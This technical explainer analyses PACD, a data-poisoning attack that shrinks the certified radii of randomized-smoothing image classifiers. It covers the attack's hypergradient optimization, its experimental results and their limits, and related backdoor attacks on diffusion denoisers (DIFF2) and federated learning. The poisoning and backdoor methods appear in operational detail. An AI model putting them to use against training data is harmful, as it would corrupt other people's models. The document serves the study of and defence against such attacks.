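Here z_c is a softmax with inverse temperature α. Averaging z_c over the noisy copies gives a soft version of each label's probability, and the attacker uses these averages in place of pA and pB in the radius formula. The resulting radius has a gradient even when it is computed from only a few copies.

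The choice of α is a compromise. Take two labels, and a noisy copy on which "ship" leads by 0.1 in score:

| α | Fraction of the vote for "ship" | Change in that fraction per unit of lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 83.2% | 2.2 |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.005 |

As α grows, each copy's vote goes almost entirely to one label, and the soft radius converges to the real one. But the gradient then vanishes for every copy except those almost exactly on the boundary, where it becomes very steep. A small α keeps the gradient gentle, but the soft radius can be far from the real one, since a good part of the vote from a copy clearly classified as "ship" still goes to other labels. Mehra and colleagues use α = 16, the value Zhai and colleagues chose for MACER.

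Mehra and colleagues use the soft radius only to make the poisons. After the victim has trained, they certify its model with the ordinary CERTIFY procedure, so their measure of the attack's success doesn't rely on the soft approximation.

### From a training pixel to a test radius

The gradient of R with respect to the poisons is called the hypergradient, and it comes from the implicit function theorem. Start with the fact that a finished training run sits at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient with respect to the weights is zero:

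∇_θ L(u, θ\*) = 0

If the attacker changes the poisons by a small du, the victim's weights shift by some dθ, and the gradient has to be zero again at the new minimum. The two effects on the gradient must cancel:

L_θu du + H dθ = 0

L_θu contains the mixed second derivatives of the loss, one for each pair of a weight and a poison pixel. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of weights. Solving for dθ gives

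dθ/du = −H⁻¹ L_θu

and the chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

dR/du = −L_uθ H⁻¹ ∇_θR

The general formula also includes a term for any direct effect of u on the upper-level cost. Here that term is zero because the poisons can affect the cost on the held-out images only through the trained weights. For the same reason, the gradient would be zero everywhere if the attacker held the weights fixed while adjusting the poisons.

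The product is easiest to read from right to left. ∇_θR measures how the average radius changes with a small change in each weight. H⁻¹ accounts for how easily the weights move, since a weight that barely affects the training loss is easy to move. L_uθ then converts the result from weights to pixels, because it measures how much each poison pixel changes the loss gradient for each weight.

The one-dimensional classifier provides a check on the hypergradient. Its trained threshold t minimizes L = ½Σ(t − x)², so t is the mean of all 2n training points. The radius of a negative test point at x₀ is t − x₀, so the derivative of R with respect to t is 1. The Hessian of L is 2n, and the mixed derivative of L with respect to t and any training point is −1. The hypergradient is therefore 1/(2n) for each poison. Moving all n negative points left by ε lowers the radius by n · ε/(2n) = ε/2, which matches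 the closed-form solution.

In that example the minimum is unique and H is easy to invert, but neither is usually true for neural networks. A network with more weights than training examples typically has infinitely many weight settings with the same minimal loss, as Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) explain in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. H is then singular, so it has no inverse, and many different values of dθ/du satisfy the equation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that these implicit methods lose any guarantee of correctness when training is non-convex. For PACD, the formula therefore gives a direction worth trying, but only retraining a fresh network on the finished poisons can show whether they work.

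### ApproxGrad

Even where the Hessian has an inverse, computing it is impractical. The CIFAR-10 attack uses ResNet-20, a small network with roughly 270,000 weights. Its Hessian has about 73 billion entries, which would take some 290 gigabytes to store. Mehra and colleagues used a workstation with 64 gigabytes of memory and two graphics cards.

The attack uses a solver called ApproxGrad, which never builds the Hessian H. It needs only the vector q = H⁻¹∇_θR, which solves the linear system Hq = ∇_θR. For any trial vector q, the product Hq is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the weights move in the direction q. According to *Nystrom Method for Accurate and Scalable Implicit Differentiation* (2023), automatic differentiation software can compute this product directly, and the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of weights.

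Each round of the algorithm has four steps:

1. Take ten training steps on the current mixture of clean and poisoned images. On CIFAR-10 each batch has 200 images, of which 20 are poisons.
2. Adjust q for ten steps to make Hq as close as possible to ∇_θR, with R computed from a batch of 20 held-out target-class images.
3. Multiply q by −L_uθ to get the approximate hypergradient.
4. Move the poison pixels a step against the hypergradient, then project them back onto the budget.

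The projection is simple for this kind of budget. With ε = 0.03, if a pixel value started at 0.40 and the step takes it to 0.46, the algorithm resets it to 0.43, the highest value allowed.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) identifies two sources of error in such a hypergradient. The algorithm applies a formula that holds only at a true minimum to weights that haven't reached one, and it solves the linear system inexactly. PACD adds two more sources, the soft radius and the small batches. Mehra and Hamm had already tested the effect of solver errors on simple ten-dimensional problems, where ApproxGrad needed at least ten lower-level steps per round to converge. When they made the Hessian singular, ApproxGrad missed the true solution even after they added a term to stabilize the linear system.

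Their alternative, Penalty, avoids the linear system by adding the squared training gradient to the attacker's loss, with a weight that increases over time. When the task was to learn which CIFAR-10 training labels to trust, with a quarter of them corrupted, Penalty produced classifiers with 79.7% accuracy, against 71.6% for ApproxGrad. On a poisoning problem without a limit on the changes, however, the two methods performed about equally well. It's hard to tell how much using ApproxGrad weakens PACD, but an attacker with a better solver may well find stronger poisons within the same budget.

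### Making poisons survive retraining

The algorithm trains the network for only ten steps per round, far fewer than a full training run. It can use so few because each round continues from the previous round's weights, which Vicol and colleagues call a warm start. A cold start would train a new network from random weights after every change to the poisons, which would take far more computation.

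A warm start has a drawback for an attacker because the network's weights come to depend on every version of the poisons it has seen, while the victim trains only on the last version. Vicol and colleagues give an example from dataset distillation, which aims to replace a large training set with a few artificial examples. With a warm start, two artificial points that kept moving during the optimization could teach a classifier a complicated wavy boundary. The two final points don't contain enough information to determine that boundary, so a new classifier trained on them alone would not learn it.

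PACD replaces the network with a randomly initialized one after every few rounds. This is a compromise between the two kinds of start, since each new network still trains on poisons that keep changing, but for much less time. Mehra and colleagues give a slightly different reason. A neural network can settle in any of many local minima, and poisons tuned to one may fail on a victim whose network settles in another. They report that reinitialization helped them find poisons that stayed effective when they retrained the model from scratch.

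### MACER, SmoothAdv and the cost of an attack

To attack a victim who uses MACER or SmoothAdv, the attacker puts that method's loss into the lower level and changes nothing else. With MACER, both levels contain a soft certified radius, which the victim increases on the training images and the attacker decreases on the held-out images.

MACER and SmoothAdv are slow to train, so Mehra and colleagues simulate a victim that needs less computation than the real one. Against MACER, they generate poisons with 2 noisy copies per image and a weight of 1 on the radius penalty, while the actual victim on MNIST trains with 16 copies and a weight of 16. Against SmoothAdv, they use one noisy copy, a two-step adversarial search and one training step per round instead of ten. The simulation is therefore rougher for these methods than for Gaussian augmentation, where the simulated and actual victims both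 train with one noisy copy per image.

The upper level is just as replaceable. Any certification procedure with a differentiable radius could take the place of randomized smoothing.

Mehra and colleagues give the running time as O(VT), where V is the number of weights and T is the number of lower-level steps. On CIFAR-10, one round takes roughly 50 to 70 gradient computations to update 20 pictures once. Ten of these are for the ten training steps. The rest are for the ten steps on the linear system, each of which takes two Hessian products. According to Engstrom and colleagues, differentiating through a backward pass takes two to three times as much computation as the pass itself, so the 20 products are equivalent to 40 to 60 gradient computations. Memory is less of a problem because ApproxGrad doesn't store the history of training.

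Mehra and colleagues did not try the attack on ImageNet because it requires so much computation. Even without an attack, training with Gaussian augmentation on ImageNet took Zhai and colleagues 54 hours on four graphics cards, about 160 times as much computation as on CIFAR-10.

Computation and memory are less of an obstacle now. Engstrom and colleagues compute exact gradients through the whole training run, which requires neither a unique minimum nor an inverse Hessian. Memory used to be the difficulty, because working backwards through training requires the weights from every step. Their algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few checkpoints and reruns parts of training to recover the rest. For a run of 10,000 steps, it can work with about 40 stored states and the computation of five training runs. They applied it to models with up to 2 billion weights.

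A poisoning attack built on REPLAY changed 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training examples and cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%. The strongest earlier attack lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same conditions. The attacker could alter labels and set pixels to any valid value, so these were not clean-label poisons. The attack targeted accuracy and did not involve smoothing, but REPLAY accepts any differentiable measure of the trained model, including the soft radius.

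Gradients through standard training code were often infinite or useless, so Engstrom and colleagues first had to modify the network and its training to make the outcome change more smoothly with the data. The poisons still worked on a standard model without those modifications, though less well, lowering its accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%.

### Poisons for the wrong training method

The attack would not need to target certified radii directly if ordinary poisons shrank them as a side effect, so Mehra and colleagues tested such poisons against noise-aware training. They kept the bilevel structure and the budget but replaced both objectives. The lower level became standard training without noise, and the upper level used cross-entropy loss to damage accuracy on the target class. They then trained five new networks on the poisoned data with each training method.

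Poisoning cut accuracy on the "ship" class of CIFAR-10 from 92.71% to 0.36% after standard training, but only from 88.84% to 88.38% after training with Gaussian augmentation. Mehra and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that poisons optimized against standard training fail when the victim uses a certified defence, and warn that this could give developers a false sense of security.

The attacker had fitted the poison to the features of a standard network, and it probably has less effect on networks trained on noisy images because they rely on different features. The poison is less likely to be lost in the noise. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is typically more than eight times as long as the largest poison that ε = 0.03 allows, which has a length of 1.66. But the noise is spread over all directions, and its standard deviation along any single one is only 0.25, so a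 consistent pattern of length 1.66 would stand out by more than six standard deviations.

The experiment is limited in two ways as evidence for PACD's objective. It measures accuracy rather than certified radii, so ordinary poisons might still shrink the radii. It also differs from PACD at both levels, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from simulating the wrong training method and how much from targeting accuracy instead of the radius.

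Other work suggests that the training method the attacker simulates matters a great deal. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to defend against poisoning. Gradient Matching, an attack on chosen test images, succeeded in 90% of trials against an undefended network trained from scratch and in none against the defended one. The defended network's accuracy on clean images was about four points lower. Poisons designed to work against robust training can do better. The ADVIN poisons of Wang and colleagues also disrupted TRADES and MART, two variants of adversarial training that were not used to make them.

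## What the experiments measured, and whether accuracy stayed intact

Training smoothed classifiers on PACD's poisoned data greatly reduced their certified accuracy on the target class, and the images of that class they still certified had smaller radii. The abstract of the PACD paper could be read to mean that accuracy stays intact, because it contrasts the attack, which targets the average certified radius of a whole class, with others that reduce accuracy.

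### The setup

Mehra and colleagues attacked the digit 8 in MNIST and the ship class in CIFAR-10. The MNIST network has two convolutional layers and labels 99.3% of digits correctly after ordinary training. The CIFAR-10 network, ResNet-20, reaches 85%. The attacker altered every training image of the target class, by at most 0.1 per pixel value in MNIST and 0.03 in CIFAR-10.

To measure the damage, the researchers trained five new networks on each training set, each starting from different random weights. They then ran CERTIFY with its usual settings on 500 unaltered test images drawn at random from the target class. With 500 images, the standard error of a certified accuracy is at most about two percentage points, far smaller than the largest effects they found.

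They also made a simpler poison for comparison, without optimization. They laid a random image from another class over each target-class image at 10% opacity, like a watermark, and then clipped the changes to the same ε. On MNIST the clipping has no effect, since the overlay can't change a pixel value by more than 0.1. On CIFAR-10 it reduces the change wherever the two images differ by more than 0.3. The watermark shows how much damage a faint pattern from another class does, so comparing it with PACD measures how much more damage the bilevel search does.

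Few attackers could alter every picture of a ship that a developer collects from the web, but someone who publishes a whole dataset could. Tao and colleagues, whose stability attacks also assume full control of the training data, give the example of an organization that releases internal data for outside assessment but does not want competitors to build a robust model from it.

### What happened to the ship class

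The clearest case is CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25. The last row of the table is the average certified radius (ACR) divided by certified accuracy, which gives the mean radius of the images that were still certified.

| Ship class | Clean training data | Poisoned training data | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACR | 0.521 | 0.059 | 89% |
| Approximate certified accuracy | 85.76% | 26.84% | 69% |
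| Mean radius of certified images | 0.61 | 0.22 | 64% |

The model trained on clean data was typical for this method, so an unusually good starting point doesn't explain the large fall. For Gaussian augmentation over all ten classes at the same noise level, Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.486 and a certified accuracy of 81.3%, which together give a mean radius of 0.60.

CERTIFY returned the correct label and a radius for about 429 of 500 ship images when the training data were clean, and for about 134 when the data were poisoned. Certified accuracy of the target class also fell in every other setting that Mehra and colleagues tried, including with MACER and SmoothAdv. The drops are harder to compare between methods. For example, they trained the CIFAR-10 models with random flips and crops except when they used SmoothAdv, which could partly explain a difference between SmoothAdv and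 the other methods.

### Clean accuracy and the other classes

Certified accuracy can fall even if the classifier doesn't mislabel more images, because CERTIFY abstains on images whose correct label leads without a clear majority.

Mehra and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for any model trained on PACD's poisons. The accuracies they report come from the experiment with poisons made for ordinary training, so they aren't evidence that PACD leaves accuracy intact.

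The certified accuracy gives a lower limit on clean accuracy. Every certified ship has the right label, apart from CERTIFY's small error rate, so the smoothed classifier still labelled at least 27% of ships correctly. For clean accuracy to have stayed at 86%, the right label would have to still be the most common one for nearly all of the roughly 295 ships that lost their certificate, with CERTIFY merely abstaining on them. This is probably true of some of them. It seems unlikely to be true of almost all, because a label that falls from a clear majority to below half will often fall behind another label as well. Clean accuracy on ships therefore probably dropped a lot, but nobody has published the amount.

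The results for PACD-poisoned models also omit the other nine classes, so they don't show whether a developer would notice the attack. Ships make up a tenth of the test set, so their losses lower the overall ACR by only 0.046 and overall certified accuracy by 5.9 points. If the other classes stayed the same, a model like the one Sun and colleagues measured would fall from an ACR of 0.486 to 0.44, and from 81.3% certified accuracy to about 75.4%. A developer with no clean model for comparison could easily attribute that drop to training choices. The overall loss could be even smaller, since in the linear example the opposing class gained the radius that the target class lost, or it could be larger if poisoning one class of a neural network also damages neighbouring classes.

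Mehra and colleagues repeated the attack with each of the ten MNIST digits and ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, using Gaussian augmentation and a separate poisoned dataset for each class. ACR fell for the targeted class in all twenty cases. So the ship class is not especially vulnerable, although they again measured only the class under attack.

### Lost certificates and smaller radii

ACR is the product of certified accuracy and the mean radius of the certified images, so the effect of each factor can be calculated separately. If the poison had only lowered certified accuracy and left the mean radius at 0.61, the ship class's ACR would have fallen from 0.521 to 0.163. If it had only reduced the mean radius to 0.22 and left certified accuracy at 85.76%, ACR would have fallen to 0.189. The two factors therefore contributed about equally to the drop in ACR to 0.059.

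For MACER at the same noise level, the mean radius of certified ship images fell 27%, from 0.71 to 0.52, compared with a 64% fall for Gaussian augmentation. MACER may protect its radii better, but the attack on it may also have been weaker, because the attacker simulated MACER training more roughly.

The calculation is seriously limited because the two means cover different ship images. Suppose four images have radii of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and a poison moves the boundary 0.4 closer to all of them. The first three now have radii of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fourth gets the wrong label. Certified accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, and the mean radius of the certified images falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The mean falls by only 0.3, although each image that is still certified lost 0.4, because the second mean leaves out the image with the smallest radius. The other three images started with a mean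 of 0.7.

If ships with small radii were also the first to lose their certificates, the drop from 0.61 to 0.22 understates how much the radii shrank for the ships that kept their certificates. Confirming this would require each ship's radius before and after poisoning. Even that comparison would be inexact, because retraining a network from different random weights changes individual radii without any poison.

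The two factors can also share a cause. As in the linear case, a single shift of the boundary made one ship lose its label and shrank the certified radii of the other three.

### What a fall in ACR means

An 89% drop in a class's ACR shouldn't be read as an 89% loss of robustness, if Sun and colleagues are right about the metric. They argue that researchers should stop using ACR for randomized smoothing altogether. They reviewed papers from four major conferences between 2020 and 2024 and found ten that proposed customized models and claimed the best results so far. Seven of the ten based that claim on ACR alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

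The first objection to average certified radius (ACR) is that it can favor a useless classifier that returns the same label for every input. This classifier's predictions on noisy copies always agree, so only the number of samples limits its certified radius. With two equally common classes and σ = 1, it can score higher than a classifier that labels 90% of the noisy copies of every input correctly, even though that classifier gets every input right and the useless one gets half of them wrong. With 50 samples, the useless classifier has a calculated ACR of 0.565, against 0.544 for the better one. It falls behind with 100 samples (0.750 against 0.756), but leads with 200 (0.913 against 0.909) and with any larger number. At the usual 100,000 samples, its calculated ACR is about 1.91, against about 1.27 for the better classifier.

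The other objection is that ACR rises far more with progress on easy inputs than on hard ones. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from zero to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that the leading training methods trade accuracy on hard images for a pA very close to 1 on easy ones. When they deliberately trained models this way, with changes that included discarding hard images and showing easy ones more often, they got the highest ACR of the methods they compared on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, their model had an ACR of 0.760, compared with 0.562 for Gaussian augmentation, but it certified only 59.3% of images at any radius, compared with 68.7%.

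For poisoning, this works in reverse. At σ = 0.25, lowering pA from 0.999 to 0.99 shrinks the radius from 0.77 to 0.58, a loss of a quarter, although fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred changes its label. Lowering pA from 0.60 to 0.50 shrinks the radius by only 0.06 but removes the certificate. An attack could therefore reduce ACR noticeably by making the classifier slightly less certain on easy images, and a percentage drop in ACR alone doesn't show which kind of loss occurred.

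In the ship experiment, small changes near pA = 1 can't explain the result. At σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.61 corresponds to a pA of about 99%, and a radius of 0.22 to about 81%. The network trained on poisoned data therefore mislabels roughly one in five noisy copies of a typical certified ship, compared with one in a hundred for the network trained on clean data. Most ships had no certificate at all. All of these measures show real damage, but the 89% figure doesn't measure how much more easily an attacker can fool the model.

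The percentage fall in certified radius also depends on the number of samples, which caps the radius at 0.95 when σ = 0.25. This cap affects the model trained on clean data more, because more of its radii are large. With more samples, those radii would grow and the poisoned model's would hardly change, so the relative fall would be somewhat larger, while fewer samples would make it look smaller.

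Averaging over a single class can also mislead. A classifier that labels everything "ship" certifies every ship at 0.95, the best possible score. A low score for ships could come from a classifier that now predicts "ship" less often and scores higher on other classes as a result. Results for all ten classes would show whether this happened. Sun and colleagues suggest publishing the whole distribution of pA over the test set, measured with many samples. For PACD, two such distributions for each class, with and without poisoning, would show how many images lost their majority and how far the rest moved towards one half.

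### Attacks on the poisoned models

Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed models with PGD to see whether the true distance to a change of label had shrunk along with the certified radius. For each test image, they ran 100 steps of the attack at distances between 0.01 and 10 and recorded the smallest distance at which it succeeded. The attack used 10 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and 20 on MNIST. In one comparison, the mean smallest distance was 1.754 for the model trained on clean data and 0.132 for the one trained on poisoned data.

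Each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, because a better attack might find a closer one. The clean model's recorded distance therefore can't prove by itself that the model was robust, but its certificates give a lower bound. The poisoned model's mean distance of 0.132 is far below the ship class's clean ACR of 0.521 at σ = 0.25, the lowest noise level used for CIFAR-10. Together, the attacks and certificates indicate that real robustness fell, along with the part of it that CERTIFY can prove.

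It is unclear how the mean counts images that the poisoned model already mislabels. An attacker doesn't need to perturb those images, so if they count as zero or close to it, the fall from 1.754 to 0.132 reflects both lower accuracy and shorter distances, as a fall in ACR would.

### Other victims and stronger defences

Mehra and colleagues tested whether the poisons still work when the attacker guesses the victim's training method or network wrongly. Poisons made for one noise-aware training method also shrank the certified radii of models trained with the others. Poisons made with ResNet-20 still worked on ResNet-56 and ResNet-110, deeper networks of the same family, in tests with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.5 and three retrainings per network. Describing the poisons as agnostic to the training procedure and the model, as the paper does, goes further than the evidence, because its standard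 poisons, made for training without noise, had almost no effect on accuracy after noise-aware training. Mehra and colleagues also did not test a network with a very different design, such as a transformer.

Weight regularization, a penalty on large weights during training, had weakened poisoning attacks in earlier work. Mehra and colleagues tested several regularization strengths on the MNIST digit 8, with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The table gives the mean ACR of three networks.

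| Weight penalty | No noise in training, clean data | No noise in training, poisoned data | Gaussian augmentation, clean data | Gaussian augmentation, poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Without noise in training, the strongest penalty protected most of the radius but lowered accuracy on clean 8s from 99% to 92%. With Gaussian augmentation, the penalty gave no useful protection. At the strongest setting, the poisoned ACR was 0.72, about the same as with no penalty. The gap between clean and poisoned models nearly closed, but only because the clean ACR fell to 0.85. This shrank the relative fall in ACR from 51% to 15%, so a developer who judged the defence by that measure would think it worked well.

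A larger ε reduced the radius more, as the linear analysis predicts, though it also makes the changes easier to see. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) reports the same pattern for adversarial training without smoothing. On CIFAR-100, with the training budget fixed at 4/255, robust test accuracy fell as the budget of a hypocritical perturbation increased. The gap between training and test robustness on the poisoned data also narrowed.

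Because of that second finding, it matters where a developer gets test images. Mehra and colleagues certified their models on clean images, but many developers split one collection into training and test sets, and an attacker who poisoned the collection will have poisoned both. In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.4, the attack cut the radius of the negative test point at 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.3. If the attacker had also poisoned that point, moving it to 0.1, its radius would have been 0.7, and a developer who certified the poisoned copy would have seen an improvement over the original 0.5. It is an open question whether radii on poisoned test images also grow in PACD's neural networks, but a developer can rule out this error only by using trusted test images.

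### One percent of the data

Poisoning a whole class requires a lot of access to the training data. In a smaller experiment, Mehra and colleagues targeted single test images. They picked five bird images at random from the CIFAR-10 test set and attacked each one separately. For each target, they poisoned the 500 closest training birds, which make up 1% of the training set and about a tenth of its birds, changing each pixel value by up to 0.06, twice the usual budget. The mean certified radius of the five targets fell from 0.63 to 0.26 across three randomly initialized networks trained with Gaussian augmentation.

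A linear classifier would be harder to attack with this little poison. By the rule for trading the number of poisons against their size, poisoning a tenth of a class at 0.06 has the same effect as poisoning all of it at 0.006, a fifth of the budget used against the ship class. A linear classifier has one straight boundary, which moves for every image at once. A neural network's boundary can bend towards one bird, and the attacker chose poisons close to that bird, which probably explains why so few were enough.

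The published results don't show whether the birds kept their labels. A mean radius of 0.26 could come from five targets that kept the label "bird" but each lost more than half of their radius, or from a few targets that lost all of it. For example, if all five had started at 0.63, and three had lost their label while two stayed the same, the mean would be 0.25. In the first case, the attack is almost undetectable to anyone who checks predictions. In the second, it is an ordinary targeted poisoning attack that changes a prediction. The individual radii would show which case occurred.

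The experiment also used only five targets from one class, which is enough to show that the attack is possible but not to estimate how often it works. The paper reports no accuracy for the other birds or for other classes. Still, this is PACD's most worrying result for practice, because placing 500 altered pictures in a scraped dataset is much more realistic than controlling a whole class.

### Later work and pretrained denoisers

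Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of PACD, or a test of it on ImageNet or on a smoothed classifier that uses a pretrained denoiser. The evidence for the attack itself therefore comes from one group's tests on two small benchmarks, with networks of the kind in use around 2020.

Denoiser pipelines give an attacker more places to put poison, because each pretrained part has its own training data. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends diffusion-denoised smoothing to other tasks and varies the noise level and the test-time attacks, but doesn't cover poisoned training data.

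The denoiser's data matter because most of the certificate can depend on the denoiser. *Denoised Smoothing* reports that adding a denoiser to a pretrained CIFAR-10 classifier improved its certified accuracy by 49% at a radius of about 0.25. On ImageNet, the improvement was 29% at a radius of about 0.5. An attacker who made the denoiser worse on pictures of ships could presumably remove much of the gain for ships.

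The closest published attack on such a pipeline is DIFF2, which Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*. It is a backdoor attack, which makes the system misbehave only on inputs that contain a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. The attacker first finds a single faint trigger that makes a classifier err when blended into almost any image. A normal denoiser would remove the trigger, so the attacker trains the denoiser to restore it whenever it is present, while still restoring ordinary images as before. The classifier behind the denoiser then receives the trigger intact and mislabels the image.

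Li and colleagues certified 500 test images from each dataset, using 10,000 noisy copies per image. The attacker designed the trigger with a ResNet-18 and had no access to the victim's classifier, a ResNet-50.

| Dataset and radius | Clean images, normal denoiser | Clean images, backdoored denoiser | Trigger images, normal denoiser | Trigger images, backdoored denoiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
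| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 61.4% | 59.8% | 59.8% | 8.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 48.3% | 44.2% | 46.7% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.5 | 28.8% | 25.6% | 27.4% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 1.0 | 17.3% | 15.4% | 16.6% | 4.7% |

Certified accuracy collapsed on trigger images but fell by at most about four percentage points on clean images. A developer who certified the pipeline on clean images would have little reason to suspect poisoning. PACD's damage, by contrast, appears on clean images of the target class, so a developer could find it by checking the results for each class on a trusted test set.

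At a fixed noise level, every image certified at a radius of 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, so certified accuracy can't rise with the radius. Yet for trigger images under the backdoored denoiser, it doubles from 8.7% at 0.5 to 17.4% at 1.0. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger radius disrupts the trigger by perturbing the image more, but only the noise perturbs the image. The results would make sense if the two radii were tested at different noise levels, but the paper gives σ = 0.5 for the whole experiment. The attack very likely works, because every row of the results shows a large gap between clean and trigger images, but the exact percentages need checking.

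DIFF2's success also depended on the victim's classifier. In separate tests that used the diffusion model to remove adversarial perturbations without any certificate, trigger images fooled a ResNet-50 in 78.6% of cases but a vision transformer in only 35.4%. In the main version of DIFF2, the attacker gives the victim a finished denoiser. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker only adds trigger images to the victim's fine-tuning data, which is closer to PACD's data poisoning.

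Poisoning the classifier's own training data can also work when the denoiser is clean. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) smoothed four backdoored classifiers, with and without a diffusion denoiser, and reports that the backdoors still worked at some noise levels in both cases. The denoiser greatly improved accuracy on clean images. Without it, one classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 2% at a noise level of 0.12. A denoiser can therefore make a compromised classifier usable for smoothing without removing the backdoor. The percentages for another of the four classifiers are very rough because only five clean test images were available.

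Very small certified radii after poisoning also appear in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) attacked CRFL, a defence with a provable guarantee. After the attack, CRFL could not certify any test input against triggers longer than 0.0035. Unlike CERTIFY's radius, this one limits how long a backdoor trigger can be while the poisoned model still predicts correctly. The radius grew with more participants, which diluted the attack, and with fewer training rounds.

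## Why a certificate from a poisoned model is still valid

The proof behind a smoothing certificate holds for every base classifier, including one trained on poisoned data. Poisoning changes which classifier CERTIFY examines, but the radius it returns is still valid for that classifier. The radius does not show, for example, that the label is right, though it is easy to misread that way.

### The argument step by step

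1. The base classifier f is some fixed function from inputs to labels. It may be deterministic or random, and there is no condition on how anyone obtained it.
2. CERTIFY draws its noise after training and independently of f. Each noisy copy of x therefore gets label A with the same probability pA, and the number of copies that do follows a binomial distribution.
3. For a binomial count, the lower confidence bound exceeds the true pA with probability at most α = 0.001, whatever pA is.
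4. Whenever the bound does not exceed pA, the smoothing theorem applies, so g keeps label A throughout the reported radius.

The certification steps don't use the training set. Cohen and colleagues note that their theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f and holds regardless of how it was trained. Errors come only from the random noise, so up to ten of every 10,000 certificates may be false on average, whether or not the model is poisoned.

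CERTIFY has to draw its noise after training, because an attacker who could predict the noise could produce a false certificate. With enough control over training, the attacker could make f return "ship" on exactly the noisy copies of an image that CERTIFY will use and "truck" everywhere else. CERTIFY would then count 100,000 votes out of 100,000 for "ship" and report the maximum radius of 3.81σ, although the smoothed classifier's label is "truck". Data poisoning alone can't make the noise predictable if the random number generator is sound.

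The certificate also depends on the developer deploying the same f and σ that CERTIFY was run with, and on the code matching the proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a mismatch between code and proof in a different kind of certifier, which uses a bound on how fast a network's scores can change. Because of a small error, the code certified any input whose label scores were all equal. An attacker who knew the network's weights could search for an input with all scores at zero, and the certifier would then declare the prediction robust at any distance. Tobler et al. confirmed this on models for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a third image dataset.

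After the attack by Mehra and colleagues, most ship images lost their certificates, and those that kept one had a mean radius of about 0.22. Within those radii the label still can't change, apart from CERTIFY's small error rate. Mehra and colleagues write that the guarantees of certified training "become meaningless" when the data are poisoned, but this is too strong, because the remaining guarantees are valid even though they are much weaker.

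### What a certificate can seem to prove

Someone who sees a ship picture with the label "ship" and a radius of 0.22 might conclude any of the following:

- The label is the same for every input within 0.22 of this one.
- The label is correct.
- Training on clean data would have given this label and this radius.
- If 80% of test images got certificates, about 80% of images will get them in use.

The theorem proves only the claim about nearby inputs.

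Even that claim has a practical limit, since it concerns the smoothed classifier g, which nobody can run exactly. To label an input, Cohen and colleagues provide a procedure that needs less computation, called PREDICT, which takes a vote over perhaps 100 noisy copies and abstains if the vote is too close. They point out that an attacker can make PREDICT abstain without leaving the certified radius. For an image with pA = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16. In the worst case, after a perturbation of length 1.1, only 55% of the noisy copies are classified as "ship". g still labels the image "ship", but with 100 copies, α = 0.001 and only two labels, PREDICT needs at least 67 votes, so it would abstain about 99% of the time.

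Poison can cause the same abstentions without any perturbation at test time. If it lowers pA to 0.60 on the unperturbed image, CERTIFY still finds a small positive radius with 100,000 samples, but PREDICT, with only 100 samples, abstains about 90% of the time.

### What clean training would have given

In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, two smoothed classifiers returned "ship" for the same image, with radii of 1.16 and 0.42. Suppose the first was trained on clean data and the second on poisoned data. Both certificates are valid, and they don't contradict each other because they describe different classifiers.

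Write g_D for the smoothed classifier that results from training on the clean data D, and g_D′ for the one that results from the poisoned data D′. A certificate for the poisoned model establishes that

g_D′(x + δ) = c for every δ with ‖δ‖ < R

The claim about clean training is that g_D(x) = c with the same radius, where g_D is the smoothed classifier trained on clean data. The certificate covers only changes in the input perturbation δ and does not involve g_D, so a large certified radius is no more evidence about g_D than a small one.

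The two models can even certify opposite labels for the same point. In the one-dimensional example with a threshold of 1.0, a negative test point at 0.9 gets the label "negative" with a radius of 0.1. After poisoning moves the threshold to 0.8, the same point gets the label "positive", again with a radius of 0.1. Both certificates are valid. Evaluators count the second radius as zero, but only because they know the point's real class. In use, nobody knows the class, and the two certificates look equally good.

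### True certificates on wrong labels

Descriptions of smoothing often conflate stability with correctness. For example, *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes smoothing as guaranteeing that a fixed classifier will label adversarial examples correctly. This holds only if the classifier labels the unperturbed input correctly.

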